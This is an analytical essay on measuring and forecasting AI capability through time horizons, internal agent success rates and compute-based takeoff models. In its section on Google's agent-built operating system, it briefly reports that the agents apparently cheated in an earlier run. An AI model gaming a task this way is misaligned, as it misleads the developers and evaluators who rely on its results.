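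The human times are a further source of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

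ErnestScribbler could not test for errors that grow with a task's length, which would affect the doubling time. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in six years, which is 11.7 doublings. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and a typical professional would need twice the recorded time on them, there would be 12.7 doublings and the doubling time would be about 8% shorter. The same error would matter much more over one year, when there are only two or three doublings.

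An error of this kind probably affected one of the study's checks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, they found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same year. The benchmark's task times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code, and these were especially low for the easiest repairs. Weaker models therefore seemed to have very short horizons, which made later growth look faster than it was.

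The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that every doubling in human time adds the same difficulty. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50. The uneven scale may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the best models' horizons have been longer than 30 minutes throughout.

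### METR's update of November 2026

METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November 2026, add much longer tasks and more open-ended work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their long-run trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. A month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so the current rate would put it in mid-2027.

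Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is because timing people on long tasks takes so many hours. If three people attempted each of 30 week-long tasks, they would spend 3,600 hours in total, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 study took.

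Errors in such estimates could distort the recent trend. If the time horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 hours in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months. But if the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true values, the horizon would have reached only 20 hours, doubling twice, or once every six months. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of 3.6 months should therefore allow for a noticeably slower rate, even without expecting AI progress to slow down.

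The more open-ended tasks test judgment that bears on AI research. METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations that models designed, but they graded designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both tasks, a system can't test its answer by running it, as it can with a program, so the results fit the idea that AI trails experts where feedback is slow or unclear.

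Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" at work of this kind. The grades show a gap in performance, but they don't show that AI is improving more slowly. They have no unit, so nobody can convert a rise from clearly below the bar to borderline into a doubling time and compare it with 3.6 months. There are also few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

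### Horizons in other kinds of work

In 2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. When the best model had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's software tasks, the equivalent for computer use was between one and three minutes. METR attributes this gap partly to the models' poor perception.

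The two horizons were growing at about the same rate, so computer use was roughly three years behind software but not falling further behind. That delay would shrink to under two years if computer-use horizons have since sped up to one doubling every 3.6 months. But software horizons are growing faster now than when the comparison was made. If only software has sped up, computer use has since been falling further behind, which the 2025 data could not show.

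The cause of this gap also matters for the forecast. A model that misreads the screen can fail at a one-minute task and a one-hour task for the same reason, and better planning may not help. If developers fix the misreading, the model's time horizon could jump, because it could then use the planning ability it gained from other training. In that case, a smooth trend in computer use would be a poor guide to progress and could either overestimate or underestimate it.

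For some collections of tasks, a time horizon is not very informative. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with real payments totalling over $1 million. The price of a job should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model could do it. In METR's formula, β would then be near zero, so the curve of success against task length would be almost flat, with no clear point at which success drops to 50%. The METR researcher who drew attention to this did not know the reason. Nobody has shown that success falls with task length in law or management, so a time horizon may not be informative there either.

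Kwa and colleagues tested whether models improved at different rates on different kinds of software task. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors of messiness, meaning features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about equally fast on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on either.

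This is the study's most direct evidence that messiness lowers AI performance without slowing its improvement, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and few if any required the AI to deal with other people. Kwa himself guessed at the time that horizons on the study's tasks would double every three to four months, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep to the seven-month trend. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on the study's tasks and every 7 months on realistic ones, they would grow about 100-fold and 11-fold in two years, so an initial gap would become nine times as wide.

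| Comparison | Level | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success against 50% success | 4 to 6 times shorter | The same |
| Computer use by sight against METR's software tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same in the 2025 comparison |
| Messier against tidier software tasks | Lower success at the same length | Similar |
| Judgment in AI research against checkable software tasks | Below human experts | Unknown, though models have improved |

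### Tidy tasks and people without context

Shortly after the 2025 study appeared, Steve Newman objected that many readers had taken it as a forecast for all office work. He read the study as projecting a one-month horizon in five years only for software tasks with unusually clear instructions, at 50% success, measured against people new to the project. He thought AI might also improve more slowly at other work. He compared this to manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but faster for solar panels and transistors than for wind turbines.

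Newman gave ARC-AGI-2 as an example of what the study left out. It is a set of visual puzzles that people can often solve in a few minutes but that the models of early 2025 almost always failed. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He was right that the 2025 horizon did not apply to these puzzles, but models closed the gap in about 18 months. Because a computer can check the answers to these puzzles, the higher scores are weaker evidence of progress on work with colleagues or clients.

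Newman's objection about the people in the comparison rests on an experiment by Kwa and colleagues. They gave outside contractors a few problems that METR's staff had fixed in their own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. METR describes its human times as those of a new hire or a freelancer who lacks context. Newman reasoned that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take such a person 50 minutes, someone who knew the code might need only 3 to 10 minutes for them.

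He estimated that allowing for context and requiring 80% success would delay the forecast by more than three years. Multiplying a factor of 5 to 18 for context by a factor of 5 for reliability gives 25 to 90, or 4.6 to 6.5 doublings. Those doublings would take 33 to 45 months at seven months each, but 17 to 23 months at 3.6 months each, so the same adjustments would now delay the forecast by about half as much.

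Greenblatt replied that the penalty for lacking context should shrink as tasks get longer. Someone new to a project may spend most of an hour-long task finding their way around, but he thought a job that takes an insider one month would probably take a newcomer two months, or perhaps six in a particularly difficult field, rather than 18. The right correction for month-long tasks would then be about one doubling, not two to four. He agreed that the penalty makes AI with horizons of 8 to 32 hours less useful than it sounds.

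Newman largely accepted this but noticed that it also helps the other side. If the penalty shrinks as tasks get longer, AI's time horizon is growing faster in insider time than in contractor time. Suppose a contractor needs ten times as long as an insider on a task that takes the contractor an hour, but only twice as long on one that takes the contractor two months. When AI moves from the first task to the second, its horizon doubles 8.4 times in contractor time and 10.7 times in insider time, so the doubling time would be about a fifth shorter in insider time.

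Context is therefore a weaker reason to expect long delays than the factor of 18 suggests, as long as the AI can acquire context during a long task. Another reader doubted that it can, arguing that extrapolating from current benchmarks predicts a brilliant programmer who can hardly talk to colleagues or look for missing information, and who gets only tasks that someone else has specified thoroughly. Greenblatt's reply holds for people because they ask around and remember the answers. A system that does neither would still face the outsider's penalty, however long the task is.

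Newman and Greenblatt had no measurements of AI at ordinary work to draw on. Such measurements now exist, and Naam (2026) uses them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that time horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

### Why success falls with length

How well the trend applies to other work depends partly on why longer tasks are harder for AI. Toby Ord proposed that every minute of a task carries the same risk of a mistake that makes the system fail. A system with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-hour task. If h is the length of task the system completes 50% of the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). This chance is 80% when t/h = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32, so the system's 80% horizon is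 about 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

Jacob Hilton suggested that a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In a simple model of this, each of a task's n subtasks has a difficulty drawn at random, and an AI system's ability is the highest of m draws from the same distribution. The system succeeds if the highest of all n + m draws is one of its m. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(n + m), or 1/(1 + n/m). The system succeeds half the time when n = m and 80% of the time when n is a quarter of m, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

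If length is proportional to the number of subtasks, Hilton's formula is exactly METR's curve with β = 1. The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about a fifth, which implies a flatter curve, with β = 0.86. The ratios for later models are similar. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives 80% and 50% horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18, and 20 minutes and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, a ratio of 0.22.

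| | Constant risk (Ord) | Hardest subtask (Hilton) | METR's curve with a ratio of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Success on tasks 4 times as long as the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Success on tasks 10 times as long as the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 12% |
| 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |

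Hilton's value is closer to the measurements, but this is weak evidence for his explanation. METR reads the 80% horizon off a logistic curve, the shape his explanation predicts, which somewhat favours him in the comparison. More importantly, Ord's explanation can give the same curve as Hilton's if the risk per minute differs between tasks. When the risks follow an exponential distribution, with many tasks safer than average and a few much riskier, the average of the tasks' success curves is exactly 1/(1 + t/h). With a somewhat wider spread, the ratio drops to about a fifth. The risks surely differ, since tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty for AI.

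Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative than the ratio. If failures are pure chance, a system that fails a task may well pass it on the next attempt, and a company could run it several times and keep the best result, provided it can recognise a good one. If a subtask is beyond the system, more attempts won't help. According to a reader who looked at the data, both cases seem to occur, with a model failing some tasks every time and passing others on only some runs.

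The explanations also differ in what they imply for work outside software. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, AI should struggle with any long job, however routine. If success depends on the hardest subtask, a very long job can still be easy for AI as long as no step is too hard. Greenblatt's experience supports the second explanation, since he put the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas at about 20 times METR's figure. But many office jobs contain a difficult step early on, such as finding out what a client really wants. Until AI masters that step, its horizon on those jobs could stay at a few minutes even as its horizon on software grows to months.

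The last row of the table matters for work such as payroll, where a 50% success rate is useless. A system that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time might be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 12 to 35 minutes, depending on the estimate. Nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth, because a few hundred tasks are too few to measure success rates near 100%, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

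### Why horizons grow

Neither explanation accounts for why the horizon should double at a steady pace. A theory posted on an online forum in 2026 extends Ord's explanation by replacing minutes with subtasks. In this theory, a system can't yet handle some fraction H of the subtasks in a field, so its chance of completing a task with n subtasks is (1 − H)ⁿ. If H is 2%, the system succeeds half the time on tasks with 34 subtasks. Halving H to 1% roughly doubles this horizon, to 69 subtasks.

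On this theory, H shrinks mainly because training covers more of the subtasks. Developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially, and horizons have also grown exponentially, so the horizon may be proportional to a power of the amount of relevant data. This would explain the trend, which a line fitted to dates does not, and would help predict when it should slow. The theory's author thinks developers have recently been increasing the computing power used for practice on checkable tasks by perhaps ten times a year, and expects this to fall to about four times and eventually to about 1.5 times, the pace of hardware improvement. If horizons grew in direct proportion to this computing power, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6 and then to about 20.

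The author thought the slowdown could begin as early as 2026. METR's figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far, but the human times are uncertain enough that a modest one could go unnoticed.

The theory predicts slow progress on tasks without similar training examples. Each field has its own subtasks and so its own H. A system that has practised a million software repairs has learned little about noticing that a supplier is bluffing, so its horizon in negotiation would stay short until developers collected examples of negotiation or put AI to work where it could gather them. If the theory is right, forecasters should rely less on software scores and more on how much relevant data developers are collecting in each field.

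The evidence for this part of the theory is thin. The author argues that because a statistical model with a fixed rate of unmanageable subtasks fits METR's data well, AI can't be generalising unusually far. But the fit describes how one system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit would be the same if H had shrunk because the system had learned to plan better or to check its work, and those skills could help with negotiation as well. The theory also doesn't easily explain why AI models succeed more often when they reason for longer, since longer reasoning adds no training data.

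Kwa and colleagues found some signs of such general skills when they read through failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Noticing that something isn't working is useful in almost any job. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

A good test would be a kind of work that developers have not trained for. If AI's time horizon grew there too, training examples would matter less than the theory claims. On METR's task of designing evaluations, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, but that task may not qualify. Developers badly want AI that can do research, so they may well have trained models on similar work, and outsiders can't check.

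## Evidence from real work

Researchers at OpenAI give AI agents real tasks every day, and the company has begun to publish how often the agents complete them. These tasks weren't designed as a test, so the results help show whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work, at least in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

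### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes the method, which the company updated for the November figures. An AI system goes through the records of agents' work and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving those out brings back some of the selection that affects benchmarks. The record usually shows whether a program ran after an agent fixed a crash, but it may never show whether an agent was right to recommend one experiment over another. The figures therefore probably cover checkable work better than other work. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and in the first report high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which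 results to pursue.

These choices probably make the success rate look too high and its growth too slow. Researchers tend to do the tasks they expect agents to fail themselves, so agents would succeed less than 46% of the time if they were given all the two-to-four-hour work at OpenAI. But as agents improve, researchers can give them harder tasks, which holds the success rate down. Suppose that in March 80% of the tasks were easy, with a success rate of 25%, and the rest were hard, with a rate of 15%. The overall rate would be 23%. If the two rates rose to 60% and 32% by October, but half the tasks were now hard, the overall rate would be 46%. With March's mix of tasks, it would have been 54%.

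Agents also used far more computing power. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports that shifts to more expensive models, more activity and changes in how the agents work may all contribute to such increases. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from spending more on each task.

Success without help is a strict standard, because a researcher may step in when the agent is stuck or when they have changed their mind about what they want. In the six months before the first report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could say in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, even though a month later its agents were finishing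 only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

The rates also vary by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, their time horizons would differ by a factor of about 17 using the steepness of METR's curve, or about 39 using the flatter curve implied by OpenAI's October figures. The real difference could be smaller, since checking on a training run may often be a short job. Still, both belong to the field that AI developers know best and measure most, and a forecaster with data on only one would have been badly wrong about the other.

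### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam used the OpenAI figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to test forecasts based on METR's chart. He is sceptical of runaway self-improvement, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

For each company's model, he converted its score on Epoch AI's capability index into an expected time horizon on METR's tasks at 80% success. This expected horizon was 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also compared the internal horizons with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model as of 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the 33-fold comparison uses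 the same 12 minutes, the expected horizon for OpenAI's model is about 6.6 hours.

The lower ratios are fairer because they compare each company's experience with its own model. Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also perform similarly on benchmarks, with both scoring 53 on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Since two companies with similar models report similar internal horizons, the gap is less likely to come from an oddity in one company's records. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports early complaints that Gemini 4 "struggles" in real use despite its scores, though Google stands by the model.

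The tasks and the standards differ in several ways, however, and most of the differences make the gap look bigger than it is.

One difference is whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to the code, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. OpenAI's first report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a 12-minute task might take an outsider between 1 and 3.6 hours. The gap with 6.6 hours would then shrink from 33-fold to about twofold to sevenfold. But 12 minutes is still the relevant number for a company that wants to know how much of its experienced staff's work an agent can take over.

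Another is the choice of 80% success. A METR-style curve drawn through OpenAI's two October success rates, each placed at the middle of its band, gives a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success, close to Naam's figure, and 2 hours and 13 minutes at 50%. METR's 50% horizons have typically been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 26 to 40 hours at 50%. The gap at 50% is therefore 12- to 18-fold, about half the gap Naam reports.

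Naam's post lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the capability index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into hours certainly adds error, but the gap remains without the index. METR has since measured horizons of about a working week for recent models at 50% success, which is 18 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but even a large lead would not explain the gap at OpenAI and Google, because Naam matched each company's figures to its own model. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, according to which AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

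The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark builders try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. Such requests lower horizons most at high success rates. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, excluding them would roughly double the 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to about 34. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

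Unfamiliar code and impossible requests could together explain most of the gap, but nobody has measured how much either contributes. The ratio of 33 is best read as an upper estimate of how far METR's horizons overstate what an agent can do for an experienced researcher without help.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, AI is not only worse at real work than at benchmarks but also improving more slowly at it.

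We can check this roughly by fitting the same kind of curve to the success rates for March and October.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

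At 80% success Naam seems right, since METR's horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At 50% the difference is much smaller. Over the seven months, METR's horizons would have grown about 3.9-fold, while OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold.

The 80% row is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded on 15% of the longer tasks in March rather than 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every four and a half months instead of every 19 months. Success rates on shorter tasks would be better evidence than any such curve.

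Researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would also slow the measured growth. The data therefore establish a gap in level fairly well, but they are consistent with either a widening gap or one that would stay constant if the mix of tasks did.

### More code and slightly more software

A company can complete many more tasks without producing much more of what it sells. Two 2026 studies of programmers measured different stages of this process.

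*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this is a crude test, since clumsy code can stay in a product for years. Developers under orders to double their output can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

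Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). They also found that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple formula shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose a step takes up a share f of the time a job needs, and AI makes that step k times as fast. The job as a whole then goes

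1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. For the whole to go 1.3 times as fast, f has to be about 0.36. In other words, the two results fit together if writing code was a little over a third of the work of a release and AI did nothing for the rest. Even if AI then wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. (The calculation treats activity as speed, which is generous, because some of the extra code may be of little use.)

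When different people do different steps, the limit can be stricter. A team might write 10 changes a week and have reviewers who can check 12. If AI raises the number written to 28, the team finishes 12 and the review queue grows by 16 every week. Doubling the writing speed from there would make the queue grow faster without increasing the number of changes finished.

OpenAI expects the same in its own research. In its first report, the company predicted that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, but the company did not expect research as a whole to keep pace with such measures. The median researcher in its November survey said they would give up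 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that makes each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, though people are not very good at answering such hypothetical questions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, but that people remain involved and the research is not yet significantly faster from end to end.

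One lagging task can matter much more to a forecast than its share of working hours suggests. If AI could do nine of the ten steps in approving a medicine, and the tenth still took a committee two years, patients would wait at least two years.

But slow steps can become faster. OpenAI reports that its agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure that used to hold researchers up. Several teams held regular help sessions for such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Companies can also reorganise so that a firm with a long queue of unreviewed code, for example, lets AI check the minor changes or stops reviewing them. A bottleneck measured this year may therefore be a poor guide to output five years from now.

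### Long tasks studied one at a time

Researchers can learn little from company averages about tasks that take weeks or months, because such tasks are rare and no two are alike. They can instead give an agent one long real task and describe in detail what happens. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation, and their App Store experiment is an example.

In a more ambitious case, Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had written an operating system from a single prompt. It said the work cost $916.92 and used 2.6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined what Google had disclosed.

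They found that the single prompt was "many thousands of lines" long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write. The agents seemed to have cheated in an earlier run, and the team then added safeguards and started again. Google described the final run as free of human guidance or corrections, but did not clearly define what counted as an intervention. Google also used software that restarted agents when they got stuck.

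Google's agents may also have copied existing code, since simple operating systems are common student projects and examples are easy to find online. Google raised this possibility but did not report checking for it, and outsiders could not check because Google did not release the prompt, code or logs. Even without direct copying, success on a familiar kind of program would be weak evidence that agents can write an unfamiliar one.

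Rabanser and colleagues still think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They also credit Google for publishing the cost, which many such reports leave out.

A single run is especially weak evidence about reliability. A system that succeeds only 10% of the time might still succeed on its one attempt, and if its developers quietly try ten times and report the best result, the chance that they have a success to report rises to 65%. Distinguishing a system that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 20 runs. At Google's cost per run, that would be about $18,000, which is affordable, but someone would also have to inspect the 20 operating systems the runs produced.

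Single runs are more useful for finding out why an agent fails, which an average success rate of 35% doesn't show. For this purpose, an honest account of one failure can be more useful than a promotional account of one success. A detailed log may show that an agent wrote good code for two days and then stopped because a website blocked it as a bot, or that it forgot on the third day what it had learned on the first. Being blocked is a matter of access, but forgetting would suggest the kind of missing ability that the firebreak stands for in the fire analogy.

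### Professional work outside software

There is less evidence from other professions, and much of it still comes from benchmarks that imitate the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a page about one of its smaller models, compares several models on such benchmarks.

| Test | Kind of work | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| LABBench2 | Real-world research tasks in biology | 76% to 82% |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that people can solve | Research reasoning about biological data | 81% to 88% |
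| BioMysteryBench, problems that people find difficult | Research reasoning about biological data | 34% to 49% |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 34% to 50% |
| Agent's Last Exam | Tasks on a computer desktop | 24% to 33% |

The table is evidence against a simple division in which AI is good at software and poor at everything else. Models do well on biological research tasks with definite answers, and have more trouble operating programs that office workers use all day. This doesn't show that biology is easier for AI than using a desktop, because scores on different tests have no common unit. The two halves of BioMysteryBench suggest that, within one field, tasks that are hard for people are often hard for AI.

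In an earlier test, from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems but only 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. These scores are for one model at one time, so they don't show how fast AI is improving on either kind of task.

The broadest data on ordinary office work are still MIT's preliminary results, which are based on workers' judgments. In those results, success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. In OpenAI's October figures, it fell by 11 points when task length doubled. One possible reason for the difference is that a program fails if any essential part is wrong, while a long report with a weak paragraph may still be good enough. Workers who judge a text may also miss mistakes that would crash a program.

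When success declines this slowly with task length, a time horizon means very little. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour writing tasks, and its success rate falls by 6.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in length. On that trend, its 50% horizon is about 35 hours and its 80% horizon is three seconds. The first number would imply that AI can already write reports that take a week, and the second that it can't write a sentence. For this kind of work, it makes more sense to forecast how often AI will do a particular job well enough to use, and to say who decides what is good enough.

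## Forecasting models and their assumptions about lagging tasks

Some forecasters have built mathematical models that use measurements of AI to predict when it could do virtually all cognitive tasks. Every such model needs a number for the tasks nobody has measured, such as how much more computing power they require or how quickly AI improves at them. Forecasters mostly have to guess this number because there are hardly any data on it.

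*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers models of this kind alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and simple extrapolation of trends. In the most recent large survey, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, while prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and that the most influential models lack independent validation. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do.

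A model can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them most affect the forecast date, but not whether they are true. If a forecaster assumes a two-year lag, running more simulations provides no evidence for that figure.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate them all. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result doubles effective compute.

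His model works in five steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Divide this by a gap to get the amount needed for 20% of tasks. His best guess for the gap was 10,000, which gives 10³² operations.
3. Interpolate to get the amounts needed for the percentages in between.
4. Project how fast effective compute will grow as companies spend more and improve their chips and algorithms.
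5. Let AI do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the growth in step 4.

The gap in step 2 is the model's assumption about lagging tasks. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and might grow 100-fold. At constant rates, going from 20% to 100% would take the following times.

| Gap | Fivefold growth a year | 100-fold growth a year |
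|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 3 years |

Davidson argued that the gap might be only tenfold, because human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which perhaps could not do 20% of cognitive tasks however well trained, and making an AI model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing power to train. He also saw reasons to expect a larger gap. Language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less computing power than others, and he expected tasks across the economy to vary more than benchmarks do. He noted, too, that the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single quantity, which ignores the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than at others.

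Assuming that AI could do all cognitive tasks by 2100, he gave a 50% chance that going from 20% to 100% of those tasks would take less than three years, and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research made this period about 2.5 times shorter.

Davidson's model assumes that enough effective compute will eventually automate every task, so in the fire analogy it has damp ground but no firebreaks. It also leaves out some ordinary delays. Davidson has said that the model unrealistically moves workers immediately from tasks AI has automated to tasks it hasn't, and that a more realistic treatment would slow the forecast.

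With his original settings, the model predicted AI that could do all cognitive tasks by 2040. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. But the newer data only update the growth in step 4 and don't test whether the gap is 10,000.

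### Adding up the gaps

The benchmarks-and-gaps method, one of those behind *AI 2027*, lists the lagging abilities separately. It starts by forecasting when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. An early outline of the method gave roughly even odds of this happening by the end of 2025.

The forecaster then lists what would still separate such a system from one that could do a research engineer's whole job. The outline has four gaps, plus an allowance for gaps nobody has thought of: much longer tasks, worse feedback, large existing codebases, and the need to become much cheaper or faster than people. The forecaster estimates how long each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusts the total for changes in computing power and for AI's help with research. The outline's endpoint was AI that makes algorithmic progress five times as fast,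 which its author thought quite plausible by the end of 2028.

If AI saturates the benchmark at the end of 2025 and each of the four gaps takes six months to cross, the forecast is the end of 2027. If two of the gaps take 18 months instead, the forecast moves to the end of 2029. Adding the times makes the forecast too late if AI crosses several gaps at once, and leaving out a gap makes it too early.

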